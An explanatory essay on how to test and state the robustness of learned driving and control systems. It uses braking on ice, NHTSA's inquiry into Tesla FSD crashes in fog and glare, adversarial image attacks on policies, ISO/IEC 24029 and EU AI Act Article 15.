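Feature sensitivity and worst-case searches over false observations both leave out changes in the dynamics, such as ice or worn brakes. For example, full braking from 25 mph stops a car in about 8 metres on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, but in about 64 metres on ice with a coefficient of 0.1. On the ice, the car would hit an obstacle 40 metres ahead even if its network recognized every image correctly. Simulating the car at low friction with perfect perception would reveal this danger and show that better perception wouldn't remove it. Driving at 15 mph would avoid the collision, since the car could then stop on ice in about 23 metres. A worst-case calculation over the dynamics would also reveal the danger, provided that its uncertainty set included ice.

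### Fog, dust and glare

Real crashes provide evidence about changes in visual appearance. Between October 2024 and March 2026, NHTSA investigated nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which cars were using Tesla's FSD in poor visibility. FSD includes a system meant to detect when the cameras' view is degraded and warn the driver, but in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either didn't detect the problem or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In some crashes that came to light through Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's own analysis concluded that a later update to the warning system might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

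Single-pixel sensitivities and a worst case over tiny perturbations would have been of little use against changes as large as fog and glare. Testing the controller in increasingly thick fog, real or well simulated, would probably have given warning. Such a test can measure either notion of robustness. The lowest score is the worst case over the tested range, and the rate at which the score falls as the fog thickens is the sensitivity to fog.

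However, the steering policy and the warning system need opposite sensitivities. Light haze shouldn't change the steering much, but thick fog should trigger a warning. A warning system that never gave a warning would meet a general requirement for low sensitivity. One that is too sensitive may give so many false alarms that drivers stop paying attention to them.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, contains the kind of questions a buyer or regulator could ask before any crash. NHTSA asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects, and how accurately it measures their relative speed, in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to recognize poor visibility, warn the driver and disengage, and whether changes that reduced unnecessary braking also affected how often the system missed real problems.

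The detection distances are sensitivities to named conditions, but how dangerous a given distance is depends on the car's speed and brakes. Suppose fog reduces the detection distance to 40 metres. At 100 km/h, a car needs about 49 metres to stop on a dry road even if it starts braking instantly, so it would hit a stationary vehicle. At 50 km/h, it needs only about 12 metres.

The nine crashes show that this kind of failure happens, but not how often. NHTSA suspects that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling led to under-reporting. It asked Tesla for the monthly mileage in each driving mode, but a crash rate in fog would require the mileage driven in fog. In the July letter, NHTSA still called the problem an "alleged defect", and Tesla's answers were due by 12 August.

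### A deliberate attack

Whether the threat of an attack justifies a worst-case requirement depends on what the attacker can do. Korkmaz points out that many published attacks on policies assume an attacker who has access to the policy's perception system, knows how it was trained and can alter its observations in real time. Someone with that much access to a car's computer could probably send false steering commands instead.

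Simple image changes can do more harm than a sophisticated attack. In the Atari game JamesBond, Korkmaz found that Carlini–Wagner attacks on standard policies had an average impact of 0.45, on the scale where 1 means the lowest possible score. Changing the brightness and contrast had an impact of 0.91, and shifting the image by one pixel had an impact of 0.87. By Korkmaz's measure of visual similarity, the brightness change was also much harder to notice than the attack. The attack's impact varied a lot, and the attack isn't designed to minimize the score. Still, a policy that passed a test with this attack could fail under a change that requires no knowledge of the policy.

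For the stop sign, an engineer can simulate a car whose network never detects the sign. If the car still crosses the junction safely, perhaps because it uses a map and watches for other traffic, the test covers signs that are hidden by a bag, altered with stickers or knocked over. As Gilmer and colleagues note, self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because some blow over in the wind. The test doesn't cover false signs put up by an attacker, which need a separate test.

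Attackers can also study a finished defence and adapt to it. Gilmer and colleagues cite three papers that together showed 18 proposed defences to be less robust than first reported. A worst-case test can therefore reveal a possible attack in advance if it covers everything a realistic attacker could do and targets the final version of the system. Sensitivity measurements can help by showing which objects the controller depends on, and therefore what an attacker might want to cover up or fake.

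### What standards and laws require

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), part 2 of international standard 24029, explains how to use mathematical proof to check a network and defines several robustness properties separately. It defines *stability* as the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change, and *sensitivity* as the extent to which the output varies, so the two are ends of one scale. The notes to the definitions usefully distinguish them by linking stability to noise and sensitivity to informative changes. But the note on sensitivity describes a more sensitive network as less likely to respond to an informative change, which contradicts the definition and is probably a mistake.

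*Relevance* is closer to feature sensitivity as researchers usually measure it. ISO/IEC defines it as the importance of one input's effect on the output, ranked against all other inputs. A ranking leaves out the size of the effect, so a policy that hardly reacts to any input can have the same ranking as one that reacts strongly. *Reachability* concerns whether an agent can get into a given set of states in a given environment. If those states are collisions, reachability is a closed-loop safety property.

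The standard also distinguishes local properties from global ones. A proof that a network recognizes one photograph of a car at every rotation of up to 5 degrees is local, because it doesn't cover other photographs. A global property covers all valid inputs. It is easier to specify when the inputs have clear meanings, as in an aircraft collision-avoidance system, than when they are individual pixels. A draft of ISO/IEC's part 3 defines stability as output that doesn't change under "specified perturbations", which makes the uncertainty set part of the definition.

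Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in themselves or their surroundings, and they must resist manipulation, including by adversarial examples. The article doesn't specify an uncertainty set, a limit on sensitivity or a passing score.

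Article 15 doesn't apply to high-risk systems yet. Amendments to the Act postponed these obligations when they came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The obligations will apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. These uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft have their own EU legislation, so Article 15 can affect them only indirectly, through future rules under that legislation.

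In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable across its whole operating domain and, separately, that it is robust in adverse conditions. The paper is guidance rather than law, but it comes closer than Article 15 to covering both notions.

### What a robustness claim must state

"Robust to poor visibility" is not a checkable claim, because it is unclear what result would contradict it. A made-up example of a checkable claim about a lane-keeping policy is: "In 3,000 simulated drives on dry motorways at 100 km/h, with visibility between 100 and 300 metres, version 4.2 never left its lane." Others can repeat those drives, and they know what counts as a failure. The result also implies, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 0.1% for that mix of conditions.

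If visibility varied evenly over the range, only about 150 drives had visibility between 100 and 110 metres, and the failure rate there could still be as high as 2%. The claim should therefore give separate results for different parts of the domain, or describe a search for the worst part. The limits of the domain also need to be measurable. In one ISO/IEC example, a face-detection system has to work on faces at least 40 pixels wide and high, usually with more than 70% of the face visible.

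Wibowo and colleagues argue that a claim should also state which part of the interaction changed, and whether it changed before use, during use or both. A drive that runs into a fog bank at full speed is a different test from one that begins in fog, because it also tests how quickly the system slows down or hands control to the driver. A claim should also include what happens when the car leaves its operating domain.

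A claim about attacks should describe what the attacker knew, could change and was trying to achieve. Gilmer and colleagues suggest treating an evaluation as incomplete if a defence seems to work better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, because the stronger attacker could have copied the weaker one. A claim that relies on a proof should state the exact property proved and the assumptions made. If a formal method finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the result is inconclusive.

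Readers also need to know whether the figure refers to actions, returns or crashes, and what it was without the change. A 55% success rate in fog is a drop of one percentage point if the policy succeeds 56% of the time in clear weather, but a drop of 40 points if it succeeds 95% of the time.

A robustness claim applies to one version of the complete system, including its sensors and warnings. Tesla changes FSD through software updates, and NHTSA asked which version each car was running when it crashed. After an update that could affect the result, the company needs to repeat the test or explain why the old result still applies.
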